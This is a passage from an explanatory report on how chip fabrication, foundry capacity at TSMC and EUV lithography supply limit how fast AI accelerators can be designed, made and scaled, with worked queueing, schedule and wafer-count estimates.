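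Real fabs don't slow down this much, because they have several tools of each type and schedule the arrivals. If every lot took the same time to process, the waiting in this model would be half as long, and the total time at 95% utilization would be 10.5 service times instead of 20. But the steep rise near full capacity remains. An ASML manager told Semiconductor Engineering that a fab with very low utilization can run at close to the raw processing time.

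TSMC has little reason to do that while customers want more chips than it can make, because its machines are expensive and earn nothing while idle. It can instead reduce the waiting through better scheduling, a promising use for AI. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC already uses optimization software to assign lots to machines and AI to decide when to clean them. TSMC hasn't published how much time this saves.

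### Priority lots

A fab can also speed up some lots of wafers, called hot lots, by moving them to the front of each queue. In the simple model, if the tool is busy 95% of the time and one lot in 20 has priority, a priority lot gets through in about two service times instead of 20. It waits only for the lot already in the tool and any other priority lots ahead of it. Ordinary lots slow down slightly, from 20 service times to 21.

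The advantage shrinks if many customers have it. If half of all lots had priority, they would take 2.8 service times on average and the other half would take 37. The average over all lots would still be 20, because changing the order doesn't add capacity to the tool.

Priority therefore suits the first samples of a new chip, which may fill only a few lots. An AI developer could pay to get those samples weeks or months earlier without delaying other customers much. It couldn't speed up volume production this way, because a popular accelerator takes up a large share of the fab's capacity.

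### Rapidus and single-wafer processing

Rapidus, a state-backed Japanese foundry founded in 2022, wants to move all of its wafers through the fab faster. In an ordinary fab, some machines, such as furnaces and cleaning baths, treat many wafers at once. The first wafers to arrive wait for the batch to fill, and the whole batch then reaches the next machine together and queues again. Rapidus plans to use machines that process one wafer at a time at every step.

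According to van Gerven, Rapidus promises a cycle time of 50 days instead of the usual 120, and 15 days for hot lots. Ishimaru, a senior executive at the company, showed simulations in which single-wafer processing cut cycle time by 40% or 60%, depending on the setup. The simulations come from a 2000 paper by Atsuyoshi Koike, now Rapidus's chief executive. Going from 120 days to 50 would be a 58% cut, close to the better simulated result, so Rapidus may be assuming that a modern fab can match that simulation.

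Rapidus also expects to learn faster. According to Design & Reuse, its engineers can adjust the process on one wafer, inspect the result and apply the change to the wafers that follow. With a batch, they would have to try the change on many wafers at once. Measuring every wafer also provides more data for AI models used to find ways to raise yield.

Processing wafers one at a time lowers the output of each machine. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* adds that the equipment is more complex and expensive and that moving wafers individually takes more coordination, and it suggests that production could become slower overall. For example, a furnace that holds 100 wafers for two hours finishes 50 an hour, while a single-wafer machine that takes five minutes per wafer finishes 12. The fab would need five single-wafer machines to keep up with one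 furnace, and wafers would queue if it bought fewer.

Rapidus had working transistors by July 10, 2025, only 24 days after starting its first lot, according to Converge Digest. But engineers can test transistors before a wafer has all the wiring of a complete chip, so this doesn't show that Rapidus can finish a chip in 50 days. By July 2026 the company had published no yield figure and had no customer committed to a large order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*.

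*Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) later described problems with SRAM, the fast memory on the same die as a processor's logic. On December 3, Nikkei reported that Rapidus had postponed mass production of high-performance AI chips to fiscal 2028 or later. The company's standard 2-nanometer chips are still due between October 2027 and March 2028, according to *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026).

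Customers had asked for more performance, so Rapidus had to rework the process design kit for AI chips. 凤凰网's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026), in its account of the Nikkei report, adds that the memory cells were also behind schedule. A new company starting at 2 nanometers would probably have run into delays with any production method, so these problems are weak evidence about single-wafer processing itself. But they leave the method's speed in volume production untested until at least late 2027, and later for AI chips.

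### First power-on, debugging and respins

When a wafer is finished, the fab tests each die with fine probes and records which ones work. A saw or laser then cuts the wafer into dies, and the good ones go to packaging and final test. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimates that these last stages take about six weeks, which brings the total from blank wafer to finished chip to up to 26 weeks. That figure is for advanced chips in general, and an AI accelerator with stacked memory can take longer.

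The first packaged chips go to the designers for bring-up. Engineers apply power, check the voltages and clocks, test the memory and run small programs, then move on to full AI models. Bugs that escaped simulation often appear then, because a real chip runs through many more cases. If a simulator of the whole chip runs at 1,000 clock cycles per second, a chip running at 1 GHz does in one second what takes the simulator almost 12 days.

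Bugs can be harder to diagnose on a real chip than in simulation, where engineers can look at any signal at any time. On the chip, they see only what reaches the pins or what built-in debugging circuits record, so they often have to reproduce the fault in a simulator before they understand it.

The fix depends on the bug. Sometimes software can avoid the faulty circuit, which takes little time. Designers also leave spare logic gates on the chip, so they may be able to fix an error by changing only the wiring. The fab then needs new masks for some of the metal layers, which it can use on wafers it set aside before adding the wiring. EmbeddedRelated quotes Pericom, a maker of simpler chips, as saying it could finish such wafers in as little as five weeks. An advanced processor has many more wiring layers and would take longer. An error in the transistors or in a large part of the logic means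 starting again with blank wafers.

Engineers also have to show that the chip will last, a process called qualification. In a common life test, they run sample chips at high temperature and voltage for 1,000 hours, about six weeks. The heat makes the chips age faster, so six weeks can represent years of use. Raising the temperature further would shorten the test, but too much heat causes failures that wouldn't happen in a data center. Better analysis can get more information from each test, but the chips still take time to age.

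### Building up output

A working, qualified chip may still be expensive to make because too many dies on each wafer fail. In a simple model, defects land on the wafer at random and any defect ruins a die. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, a die of 8 square centimeters, about the size of one in a leading Nvidia GPU, has a yield of 45%. Halving the number of defects raises the yield to 67%, which means almost 50% more good dies per wafer. In practice, designers include spare computing units and switch off faulty ones, which makes many defective dies usable.

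Engineers raise yield by finding the source of each kind of defect, changing the process and waiting to see whether the next wafers improve. Each attempt can take weeks or months, so a shorter cycle time helps here too. Futurum's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* estimates that chips on advanced nodes now take about a year from tape-out to reach a commercial yield, compared with three to six months on mature nodes. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimates that perfecting the process and raising output takes around 24 weeks.

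Some of this work is specific to the node and some to the individual chip. TSMC usually begins trial production on a new node about a year before volume production, according to SemiAnalysis, and it starts with products that are easier to make. A company that brings a new design to an established node benefits from what the foundry learned on earlier chips. An AI designer could choose an established node to get its chip sooner, but it would give up the speed and energy savings of the newest node.

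### One schedule from start to finish

The effect of faster design depends on how long all these stages take together. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip takes 18 months to design, four to fabricate, and two to package and test. Bring-up then takes six months, including four for one respin, for a total of 30. The four-month respin assumes a wiring fix or a priority lot, because repeating fabrication and packaging at the ordinary pace would take six months.

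| Case | Design | Fabrication | Packaging and test | Bring-up and respin | Total months | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary schedule | 18 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 30 | 1.0 |
| Design ten times as fast | 1.8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 13.8 | 2.2 |
| Instant design | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary design, no respin | 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 26 | 1.2 |
| Design ten times as fast, no respin | 1.8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 9.8 | 3.1 |
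| Instant design, no respin | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 3.8 |
| Instant design, no respin, 50-day fabrication | 0 | 1.6 | 2 | 2 | 5.6 | 5.4 |

If design becomes *s* times as fast, the whole schedule becomes 30 / (18/*s* + 12) times as fast. This is Amdahl's law. However large *s* is, the speedup can't exceed 30/12, or 2.5, while the other stages take 12 months. Making design ten times as fast saves 16.2 months, and making it instant saves only another 1.8.

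Once design is that fast, avoiding a respin saves four months, more than any further speedup could. An AI designer should therefore use some of the time it has saved to check its work. In this example, an extra month of verification is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a respin by more than 25 percentage points.

The schedule also depends on the fab having room when the design is ready. According to Culpium, TSMC's customers now have to commit to capacity about six months before manufacturing starts. If design takes 18 months, a company can do this during the design work. If design takes 1.8 months, the company has to reserve wafers about four months before design begins, or the finished design will have to wait for capacity. A large customer could book capacity on a node and decide later which chip to make, but a start-up would struggle to finance this.

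Nvidia announced Rubin in June 2024 and began volume shipments of the rack in the third quarter of 2026, 25 to 28 months later. Design may have begun before the announcement, so the 30-month total is plausible.

The example is less accurate about the months after tape-out. Rubin's chips were back from the manufacturers roughly four and a half months after tape-out, compared with six in the example. Priority lots may explain the difference, though Nvidia hasn't said whether it used them.

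Volume shipments then took another six to nine months, even without a known respin. The example allows only two months for bring-up without a respin, and it leaves out the time to raise output, assemble racks and make six different chips work together. Rubin therefore took a year from tape-out to volume shipment, as long as the example takes with a respin. If designing a product like this took 18 months, making design instant would again speed up the whole process by only about 2.5 times, and the largest remaining delay would come after the first working chips arrived.

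## Dependence on a few foundries and the time it takes to add a fab

A chip can go from tape-out to volume shipment in a year only if a fab has room for it, and for a leading AI accelerator that fab is nearly always one of TSMC's. TSMC took a record 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and the Chinese company SMIC third with 5.4%, according to 金融界's *TrendForce：二季度全球前十大晶圆代工厂合计产值接近534.9亿美元 再创新高* (2026), which uses the same TrendForce data. These shares cover all chips, including older types that many companies can make. TSMC's share of advanced chips is about 90%.

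### Why so few companies make leading chips

A process node is largely a collection of recipes that specify the temperature, pressure, timing and other settings for each step. A change to one step can spoil the result of a later one. Engineers can't calculate all the right settings in advance, so they run wafers, measure them and adjust. Wei told analysts on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it now takes five to seven years to develop a node such as A14, the planned successor to N2, build the capacity and raise output.

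Foundries keep learning during production, where the largest producer has an advantage. Suppose a fault ruins one wafer in 10,000. A company running 90,000 wafers a month would get about nine cases a month and could look for a pattern. A pilot line running 1,000 wafers a month would average ten months before its first case. Tom's Hardware suggests that TSMC may learn even faster by starting a node in several fabs at once, because each fab produces its own data on defects and TSMC can copy a fix from one to the others.

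Much of the know-how is in engineers' heads. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said TSMC reserves land in Taiwan for its newest node because production has to work closely with R&D. TSMC also runs a program, One Team, to pass knowledge from its developers to its fabs, and says this made technology transfer 20% faster for N2 than for N3. If TSMC needs a special program to move a process within the company, a rival would find it much harder to copy one from outside.

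Adding fabs is also expensive. TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, about a quarter of what it spent on expansion over the previous ten years. Samsung's foundry business took in $3.26 billion in the second quarter. At that rate, it would have to spend nearly five times its annual revenue to match TSMC.

Samsung could draw on its large profits from memory chips, and Intel has the support of the US government. When an analyst raised this in July, Wei replied that money and government help are welcome but matter less than technology, manufacturing and customers' trust. Wei has an interest in saying so, but the slow progress of state-backed Rapidus is some evidence for his claim.

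### Samsung and Intel at 2 nanometers

TSMC, Samsung and Intel all began producing 2-nanometer-class chips in 2025. They now differ mainly in volume and customers. N2, TSMC's 2-nanometer process, rose from 3% of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 8% in the third. Tom's Hardware estimates that TSMC will be able to start about 90,000 N2 wafers a month by the end of 2026, compared with about 40,000 at Intel's Fab 52 once it is running fully. Both figures are rough, since neither company publishes its capacity.

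Intel mostly makes its own processors. Its foundry division had revenue of $17.8 billion in 2025, but other companies paid only $307 million of that, mainly for packaging. Samsung has more outside customers. According to 金融界, Samsung won new orders for advanced chips in 2026, including the base dies of HBM stacks, but its market share fell because its rivals grew faster.

Few AI chips come from either company. In March 2026 Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, could name only one data center AI chip that Samsung makes, a new Nvidia processor, along with a large Tesla order for robot chips (interview in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*). According to the industry blog SemiWiki, no other foundry competes with TSMC at 3 nanometers.

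### Moving a design to another foundry

A company that can't get enough wafers from TSMC might move its design to Samsung or Intel. It could keep the architecture, the register-transfer code and most of the code's tests, but it would have to redo much of the physical design because each foundry has its own layout rules, standard cells and ready-made memory blocks, all matched to its own transistors. Designers would run synthesis with the new cells, place and route the chip again, and repeat sign-off.

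The circuits that connect the chip to its memory and to other chips are especially hard to move to another process. They are partly analog, so their behavior depends closely on the process, and designers want to see them working in a test chip before relying on them. The chip then needs new masks and another round of bring-up.

A company can have two foundries make the same chip. In 2015 Apple had both Samsung and TSMC make the A9, the processor in that year's iPhone, which meant doing the physical design twice. TSMC says a customer needs about five years to understand a foundry's technology, make test chips, prepare capacity with the foundry and raise output.

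Moving an existing chip design to another foundry with spare capacity would take less than five years. A reasonable guess is 20 months, with eight to redo the physical design and 12 to go from tape-out to volume shipment. AI could shorten the physical design work. Nvidia's system for converting standard cells already does one part of it, and layout agents do others. If AI cut the eight months to two, the move would take 14 months.

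Cheaper physical design could also weaken lock-in by letting a company keep a second version of its chip ready for a different foundry and start production as soon as capacity appears there. The company would still need that foundry's confidential design kit and some test wafers, and the foundry would need spare capacity at a competitive yield.

TSMC is making it easier for customers to stay. Its A13 process, due in 2029, will accept designs that follow the rules for A14, so customers can reuse circuit blocks when they move to it. This reuse would also make staying with TSMC easier for an AI that designs chips.

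### Who gets the wafers

TSMC can't make as many advanced chips as its customers want, and it doesn't raise prices enough to bring demand down to what it can supply. Wei said in July that the company would not suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold, because its customers could not survive it. TSMC therefore has to decide how many chips each customer gets, which depends heavily on when it orders, how firmly it commits and how TSMC judges the customer's prospects.

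Patel's account of how Nvidia got its share shows how this may work. He said Nvidia told TSMC how much capacity it wanted much earlier than Google or Amazon did. It offered orders it couldn't cancel or return, and may have paid deposits. TSMC also checked whether suppliers of memory and circuit boards could support that many chips, and found that Nvidia had reserved those parts too. Google and Amazon had delays with some of their own chips, which made their forecasts less convincing. The interviewer recalled a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia would have more than 70% of N3 capacity by 2027. Patel didn't correct the figure and said Nvidia was getting the majority.

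Patel says Google's orders for TPUs rose several times within six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, largely because it had agreed to sell about a million of them to Anthropic. Google asked for still more when demand for its own AI models took off, but by then TSMC had sold out. TSMC could offer perhaps 5% to 10% more for 2026, and any larger increase would have to wait until 2027. Patel pieced this account together from data on wafer orders and data centers and calls it "the narrative I've spun myself". Neither Google nor TSMC has confirmed it.

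Patel also thinks that TSMC ranks customers by the kind of chip they make. In this account, TSMC was more willing to allocate wafers to Amazon for Graviton, its general-purpose CPU, than for Trainium, its AI accelerator, because CPU sales grow more slowly but more steadily.

TSMC describes its policy differently, and said in April that it does not "pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". But in July Wei said that the company works with customers to balance its supply between general-purpose processors, GPUs and other accelerators, so it does make such choices. Wei also said that each customer's forecast is honest, but that the forecasts are all ambitious and their total is too high. Instead of simply adding up the orders, TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centers, down to the racks, to make sure that its chips won't sit in storage. This fits the part of Patel's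 account in which TSMC looked for evidence behind Nvidia's orders, but it doesn't confirm the shares.

Customers' shares of TSMC's advanced capacity can also change within a year. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) cites supply chain sources who said in September that Nvidia and Apple still dominated this capacity, but that Amazon's chip design unit had received more 3-nanometer wafers after taping out more AI chips. By October, supply chain sources thought TSMC was becoming more open about using its bargaining power, according to *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026).

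Wafer allocation limits the value of a better design. Suppose one company has 70% of the wafers on a node and another has 5%, and an AI designs a chip for the smaller company that does twice as much work per wafer as the larger company's chip. The larger company still adds seven times as much computing power. If the larger company had the same AI, it could apply the improvement to 14 times as many wafers. AI-driven chip design is therefore more valuable to companies that have already reserved capacity than to a newcomer that has only the design.

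### How long it takes to build a fab

Wei says a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. A company first needs a site with enough power, water and permits. It builds the shell on foundations that keep out vibration, then fits out a cleanroom with filtered air and pipes for very pure water and gases. Next it installs and adjusts the machines. Engineers then run test wafers until the results match those of an existing fab, and customers check that chips from the new line perform as well as those from the existing one. Output can rise only after these checks, and yield usually improves as it does.

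A data center takes less than a year to build, and Patel says Amazon has built some in as little as eight months. A company that decides in 2027 to build a data center could open it in 2028, but its chips would mostly come from fabs that TSMC had decided to build by about 2025. If better AI suddenly made computing power more valuable in 2027, a fab started in response would produce its first chips in 2029 or 2030 and reach full output between 2030 and 2032.

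Construction of TSMC's second fab in Arizona was complete by April 2026, TSMC was installing machines in October, and volume production should start in the third quarter of 2027. That leaves at least 14 months between finishing the building and starting volume production, even though TSMC has run the same process in Taiwan since 2022.

| New 3-nanometer fab | Status in October 2026 | Planned volume production |
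|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan (announced in April) | On schedule | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Building finished, machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, Taiwan (announced in October) | Newly announced | First half of 2028 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | In progress | 2028 |

These dates come from 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October earnings call, and AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* gives the same dates for the last three. The fab that TSMC announced in October is due to start volume production 15 to 20 months after the announcement, compared with the usual two to three years plus ramp. TSMC may have begun preparing the site before the announcement, and it already has a large cluster of fabs in the same science park. A new fab can evidently start production sooner on a prepared site with experienced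 builders nearby.

AI already helps a little with the later steps. TSMC says that AI-assisted comparison of machine settings has cut more than 20% from the time it needs to validate new machines and bring them to volume production. If that step used to take six months, a 20% cut would save about five weeks.

### TSMC's expansion in 2026

TSMC builds its large fabs in phases, each of which works much like a separate fab. It used to build about four phases a year. In 2025 and 2026 it built or converted nine a year, according to Tom's Hardware, and by October 2026 it had nearly 20 fabs under construction.

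N2 shows the change most clearly. TSMC plans to produce it at five phases within its first year, starting with three and adding two in the second half of 2026, which Tom's Hardware calls unprecedented. TSMC expects first-year N2 capacity to be 45% higher than N3's at the same stage. In the spring, it planned to increase capacity for N2 and its variant A16 by 70% a year through 2028. Two years of growth at that rate would raise capacity from 90,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to about 260,000 at the end of 2028. Wei said in July that TSMC had since planned even faster growth, and in October that annual N2 capacity would more than double in 2027.

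Spreading N2 production over several phases also reduces risk. Contamination or a failed machine in one phase needn't stop the others, and because the phases are in two cities, a local power failure would affect only some of them.

A quicker way to add 3-nanometer capacity is to convert a 5-nanometer line. The two processes share 85% to 90% of their machines, and TSMC runs both at one large site in Tainan. Conversion avoids the wait for a new building and most of the wait for machines, but it reduces the supply of 5-nanometer chips, which still bring in 28% of TSMC's wafer revenue.

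A line converted from N5 to N3E may also produce fewer wafers, because N3E has 19 EUV layers and N5 has about 14. If EUV machines limit output, a line that made 10,000 N5 wafers a month could make only about 7,400 N3E wafers with the same machines. TSMC can add machines or shift work between fabs, so the loss may be smaller.

The new 3-nanometer fabs are a change of policy for TSMC, which had not previously added capacity to a node after reaching its target. N3 reached about 60,000 wafers a month at two or three phases in 2023, which suggests roughly 25,000 per phase. Patel estimates that each gigawatt of Rubin systems requires about 55,000 N3 wafers. One phase could therefore supply processor dies for about 5.5 gigawatts a year, more than a quarter of the 20 gigawatts that Patel expected the United States to add in 2026.

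Even this expansion hasn't caught up with demand. According to 第一财经's *台积电季度净利润创新高* (2026), Wei said in October that the gap remained large and that TSMC couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers were still raising their forecasts.

### Why suppliers hold back

TSMC and its suppliers could have started expanding earlier, but they didn't, partly because chip factories are expensive to leave idle. During the pandemic, chipmakers expanded to meet a shortage, but demand for phones and computers then fell, and memory makers lost billions of dollars in 2023. A company that has been through a slump like this tends to treat a boom as temporary.

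The caution compounds along the supply chain. According to Patel, AI developers know how much computing power they want, Nvidia plans for a little less, and each supplier below Nvidia plans for less again, in some cases half. If four companies in a row each cut the forecast they receive by 10%, the last one prepares for 66% of the original demand. Because every stage is needed, the most cautious supplier can limit all the others, even if every machine works perfectly.

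TSMC's strong position lowers the cost of building too little, because most customers have no good alternative and will buy the wafers later. If it builds too much, it has to pay for the empty fabs itself. Competition reduces this advantage, and Wei said in October that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. The company is in talks about using capacity at Terafab, a chipmaking project started by Tesla and SpaceX, but it insists on operating any such fab.

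The usual way to ease suppliers' fears of a glut is for customers to pay for capacity in advance, which shifts much of the risk to them. Patel says that Nvidia, Amazon and Google are already doing this. TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion in July, and said it would spend far more over the next three years than over the past three. Some of the increase pays for higher machine prices, as Wei acknowledged, so wafer output won't grow as fast as the budget.

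The reply is convincing for future capacity, but a deposit doesn't speed up construction or shorten the production ramp. The money also has to reach the supplier that is holding back, which may be several steps away from the customer. Deposits favor large, established companies. Patel recalls that for about four months many suppliers of computing power refused to sign deals with OpenAI because they doubted it could pay, and they changed their minds only after it had raised more money. An AI that could prove its forecasts were right might help, but suppliers would have to believe it years before the demand arrived.

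### Taiwan and the Arizona fabs

Most of this capacity is in Taiwan, where TSMC plans to build 13 more advanced fabs and packaging plants over the next several years, compared with five or six elsewhere. The obvious dangers are a large earthquake and a Chinese attack or blockade. Taiwan depends on imported fuel, so a blockade could stop the fabs without damaging them. When conflict in the Middle East threatened energy supplies in April 2026, TSMC told investors that the government had secured enough liquefied natural gas through at least May.

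Patel estimates that if Taiwan's fabs were lost, Samsung and Intel could supply perhaps 10 to 20 gigawatts of new AI computing power a year by the end of the decade, instead of the hundreds the industry might otherwise add. This is a guess about an extreme case, but both companies' low market shares make a very large fall plausible. Flying TSMC's engineers out wouldn't solve the problem quickly, because they would need new fabs, and some of the machines for those fabs contain chips made in Taiwan.

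TSMC's Arizona fabs are slowly reducing the risk. The first already makes 4-nanometer chips, and its capacity was due to grow 1.8 times in 2026. Production of 3-nanometer chips should follow in 2027 and 2-nanometer chips later in the decade. In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its plans for the state, bringing the total to $265 billion, which will pay for at least four more fabs and packaging plants, but it gave no firm schedule for them. It is also considering Texas. StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of TSMC's January earnings call, says that a significant share of 2-nanometer capacity will eventually be in the United States, with Taiwan remaining the main base.

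For now, TSMC's Arizona fabs get each process years after its fabs in Taiwan do. N3 went into production in Taiwan in late 2022 and will reach Arizona nearly five years later. As long as TSMC keeps its newest nodes beside its research center, an AI company that wants the most advanced process will have to get its chips from Taiwan. If Taiwan were cut off, Arizona could keep making somewhat older accelerators, but someone else would have to package the dies that are now sent to Taiwan.

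## Lithography machines and the ceiling they set on chip output

Every advanced fab needs EUV machines, and ASML expected to ship only about 65 of its standard model in 2026. Patel thinks that by 2028 or 2029 the supply of these machines will limit AI computing more than anything else in the supply chain. In March 2026 Patel estimated that the world's EUV machines in 2030 could make enough chips each year for about 200 gigawatts of new data centers. AI companies often count chips by the power they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. ASML has raised its plans since the estimate was made, so it needs redoing.

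### How an EUV machine prints a layer

A lithography machine works like a slide projector that shrinks the picture, with the mask as the slide and the wafer as the screen. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with wavelengths of 193 nanometers or longer, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light at 13.5 nanometers.

The machine makes this light from tin. According to ASML, a generator fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin into the machine every second. They travel at 70 meters per second, so they are 1.4 millimeters apart. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger pulse turns it into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost many of their electrons. The plasma gives off EUV light. Patel describes three laser pulses per droplet, but Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking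 tech* explains that the three-pulse method is for a future light source and isn't in any machine that ASML ships.

Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. *The light behind the digital age*, from the German company ZEISS, which makes the mirrors, describes how each one has up to 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, a few nanometers thick. Every boundary between layers reflects a little light, and the layers are the right thickness for these reflections to reinforce one another, but a mirror still reflects at most 70% of the light. After ten reflections, less than 3% would be left, which is why the source has to be so powerful.

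A large mirror called the collector gathers the light from the plasma. More mirrors shape it into an even band and direct it onto the mask, which is a mirror with a pattern of light-absorbing material on top. The last set of mirrors, the projection optics, shrinks the pattern to a quarter of its size and focuses it on the wafer.

The band of light covers only a thin strip at a time, so the mask and the wafer move in opposite directions while the machine scans the pattern across an area of 26 by 33 millimeters, which is the maximum size of a die. The wafer then moves along and the machine repeats the scan, dozens of times per wafer. Patel says the moving stages accelerate at about nine times the force of gravity.

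Each new layer also has to line up with the ones below so that, for example, vertical connections land on the metal lines beneath them. Between two EUV exposures, the wafer may go through dozens of deposition, etching and cleaning steps, which can distort it slightly. Patel puts the permitted error between layers, called overlay, at around 3 nanometers. Because small errors in the stages, mirrors and mask add up, most parts have to be accurate to within a nanometer.

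### Building and moving a 200-ton machine

An EUV machine is as big as a school bus, weighs about 200 tons and has hundreds of thousands of parts, according to ZEISS. Patel divides it into four main modules. In San Diego, ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the light source, which uses a laser from the German company TRUMPF. In Connecticut, ASML makes the stage that carries the mask. The wafer stage and the optics come from Europe.

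ASML puts the modules together in the Netherlands and tests the machine. Its engineers then take it apart, fly it to the customer on several planes, rebuild it and test it again. Patel says this takes many months. A machine that leaves the factory late in one year may therefore print few wafers before the middle of the next.

ASML is cutting the time it takes to build a lithography machine from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026). The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that the company is speeding up production by shortening its tests and using cleanroom space that its researchers had used.

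Little's law, which relates a fab's output to its cycle time, also applies to assembling lithography machines. If ASML has room to assemble a fixed number of machines at once, cutting the time for each from 22 weeks to 15 or 16 raises output by 38% to 47%. That covers the 30% increase ASML plans for 2027 and part of another 30% in 2028. It also explains how ASML could promise both increases without a new building.

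### Mirrors and light sources

Zeiss, ASML's only supplier of EUV optics, can't speed up as easily. According to ASML's annual report for 2025, Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines ASML can make. A set of standard EUV optics has more than 35,000 parts. If one of the mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be about a tenth of a millimeter tall. Technicians reach that smoothness by repeatedly polishing and measuring the surface, so a single mirror takes months.

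Zeiss can work on many mirrors at once, so a slow process need not mean low output. But each extra mirror in progress takes up space, measuring equipment and the time of specialists who need long training. Zeiss broke ground on an expansion at its main site in Oberkochen in May 2022. ZEISS (2026) announced in July that staff were moving into the first building, an office block, and that others would open in stages. The project will add about 25,000 square meters for production and related work, but most of that space was not yet available after four years of construction.

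Zeiss rejects the idea that it will hold ASML back. A Zeiss executive told Bloomberg that the company could expand further if necessary (van Gerven, 2026, *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns*). Van Gerven also points out that Zeiss has limited the supply of EUV machines twice before, when chipmakers first adopted them and during the pandemic.

ASML's purchases from Zeiss rose 19% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, well below the 30% annual growth in machines that ASML now wants. The comparison is rough because the purchases include optics for older kinds of machine and because prices change. By the end of 2025, ASML had also tried to remove the financial obstacle by lending Zeiss €1.91 billion and paying another €1.19 billion in advance for optics.

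A stronger light source would get more wafers out of each set of mirrors, because a brighter beam exposes each wafer faster. ASML is developing a 1,000-watt source that would hit 100,000 droplets a second and be about twice as powerful as the ones Patel describes in use. ASML expects the new source to make machines 50% faster by 2030. heise online's *EUV Lithography* adds that ASML sees a clear path to 1,500 watts and no fundamental obstacle to 2,000. But the 1,000-watt source is still years from commercial use, and more light doesn't shorten the time a machine spends moving and aligning wafers.

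### The 200-gigawatt calculation

Patel's calculation starts with the number of wafers needed for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems. A "pass" means that an EUV machine exposes one layer across one whole wafer.

| Type of wafer | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV passes per wafer | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometer processors | 55,000 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| 5-nanometer chips | 6,000 | About 14 | 0.1 million |
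| Memory | 170,000 | About 5 | 0.8 million |
| Total | 231,000 | | 2.0 million |

Patel gives the wafer counts, the 20 passes for 3-nanometer wafers and the total of about 2 million passes. The 14 passes for 5-nanometer wafers come from Shilov's count of EUV layers in TSMC's N5 process. Subtracting the 3- and 5-nanometer passes from the total leaves the memory figure. Memory accounts for about 40% of the passes, so a design with a third less memory would need about 13% less EUV time.

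Patel assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. Its yearly output is therefore:

75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds up to 3.5. Those machines can make chips for one gigawatt every year.

In March, Patel put the number of EUV machines in use at 250 to 300. ASML would add 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more each year after that, reaching about 100 in 2030. That would bring the total to about 700 by the end of 2030, enough to make about 200 gigawatts of chips a year if each gigawatt takes 3.5 machines.

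The 200-gigawatt figure is an upper limit for AI, because phones, PCs and ordinary servers need EUV machines too. If AI got half of the machine time, the limit would be 100 gigawatts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked about adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of the full 200 gigawatts.

EUV machines cost little compared with the data centers that use the chips they make. Patel estimates that 3.5 machines cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of data center capacity costs about $50 billion. If ASML tripled its prices, the extra $2.4 billion would be only about 5% of the cost of the first gigawatt, and the same machines would later make chips for many more. AI companies could therefore pay far more for EUV machines, but they would still have to wait for ASML and Zeiss to build them.

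### How many wafers does a machine really print?

The least certain number in the calculation is 75 wafers an hour. In *ASML Holding NV* (2026), a transcript of the company's October results interview, finance chief Roger Dassen says its current machine processes 230 wafers an hour. At that rate, a machine would make 1.8 million passes a year, a gigawatt would need only 1.1 machines, and 700 machines could supply more than 600 gigawatts.

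Much of the gap probably comes from how ASML rates its machines. It bases the official speed on a standard amount of light per wafer, but fabs often expose the finest layers for longer because too little light leaves ragged edges and missing features. Many of the machines in use are also older and slower.

TSMC's production gives a rough way to compare the two speeds. Making 180,000 3-nanometer wafers a month, at 20 passes each, takes 43 million passes a year. That would require 73 machines at Patel's speed but only 24 at the rated one. Zeiss has delivered more than 300 sets of EUV optics, so if 24 machines could make all of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers, it's hard to see why chipmakers would be so short of machines. Patel's figure is therefore probably much closer to the speed in actual production, but it could easily be off by 20% or 30%, which would move the ceiling by as much.

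The number of EUV layers matters less. If each 3-nanometer wafer needed 25 passes instead of 20, a gigawatt would take 3.8 machines and the ceiling would fall to about 180 gigawatts.

### ASML's plans since March 2026

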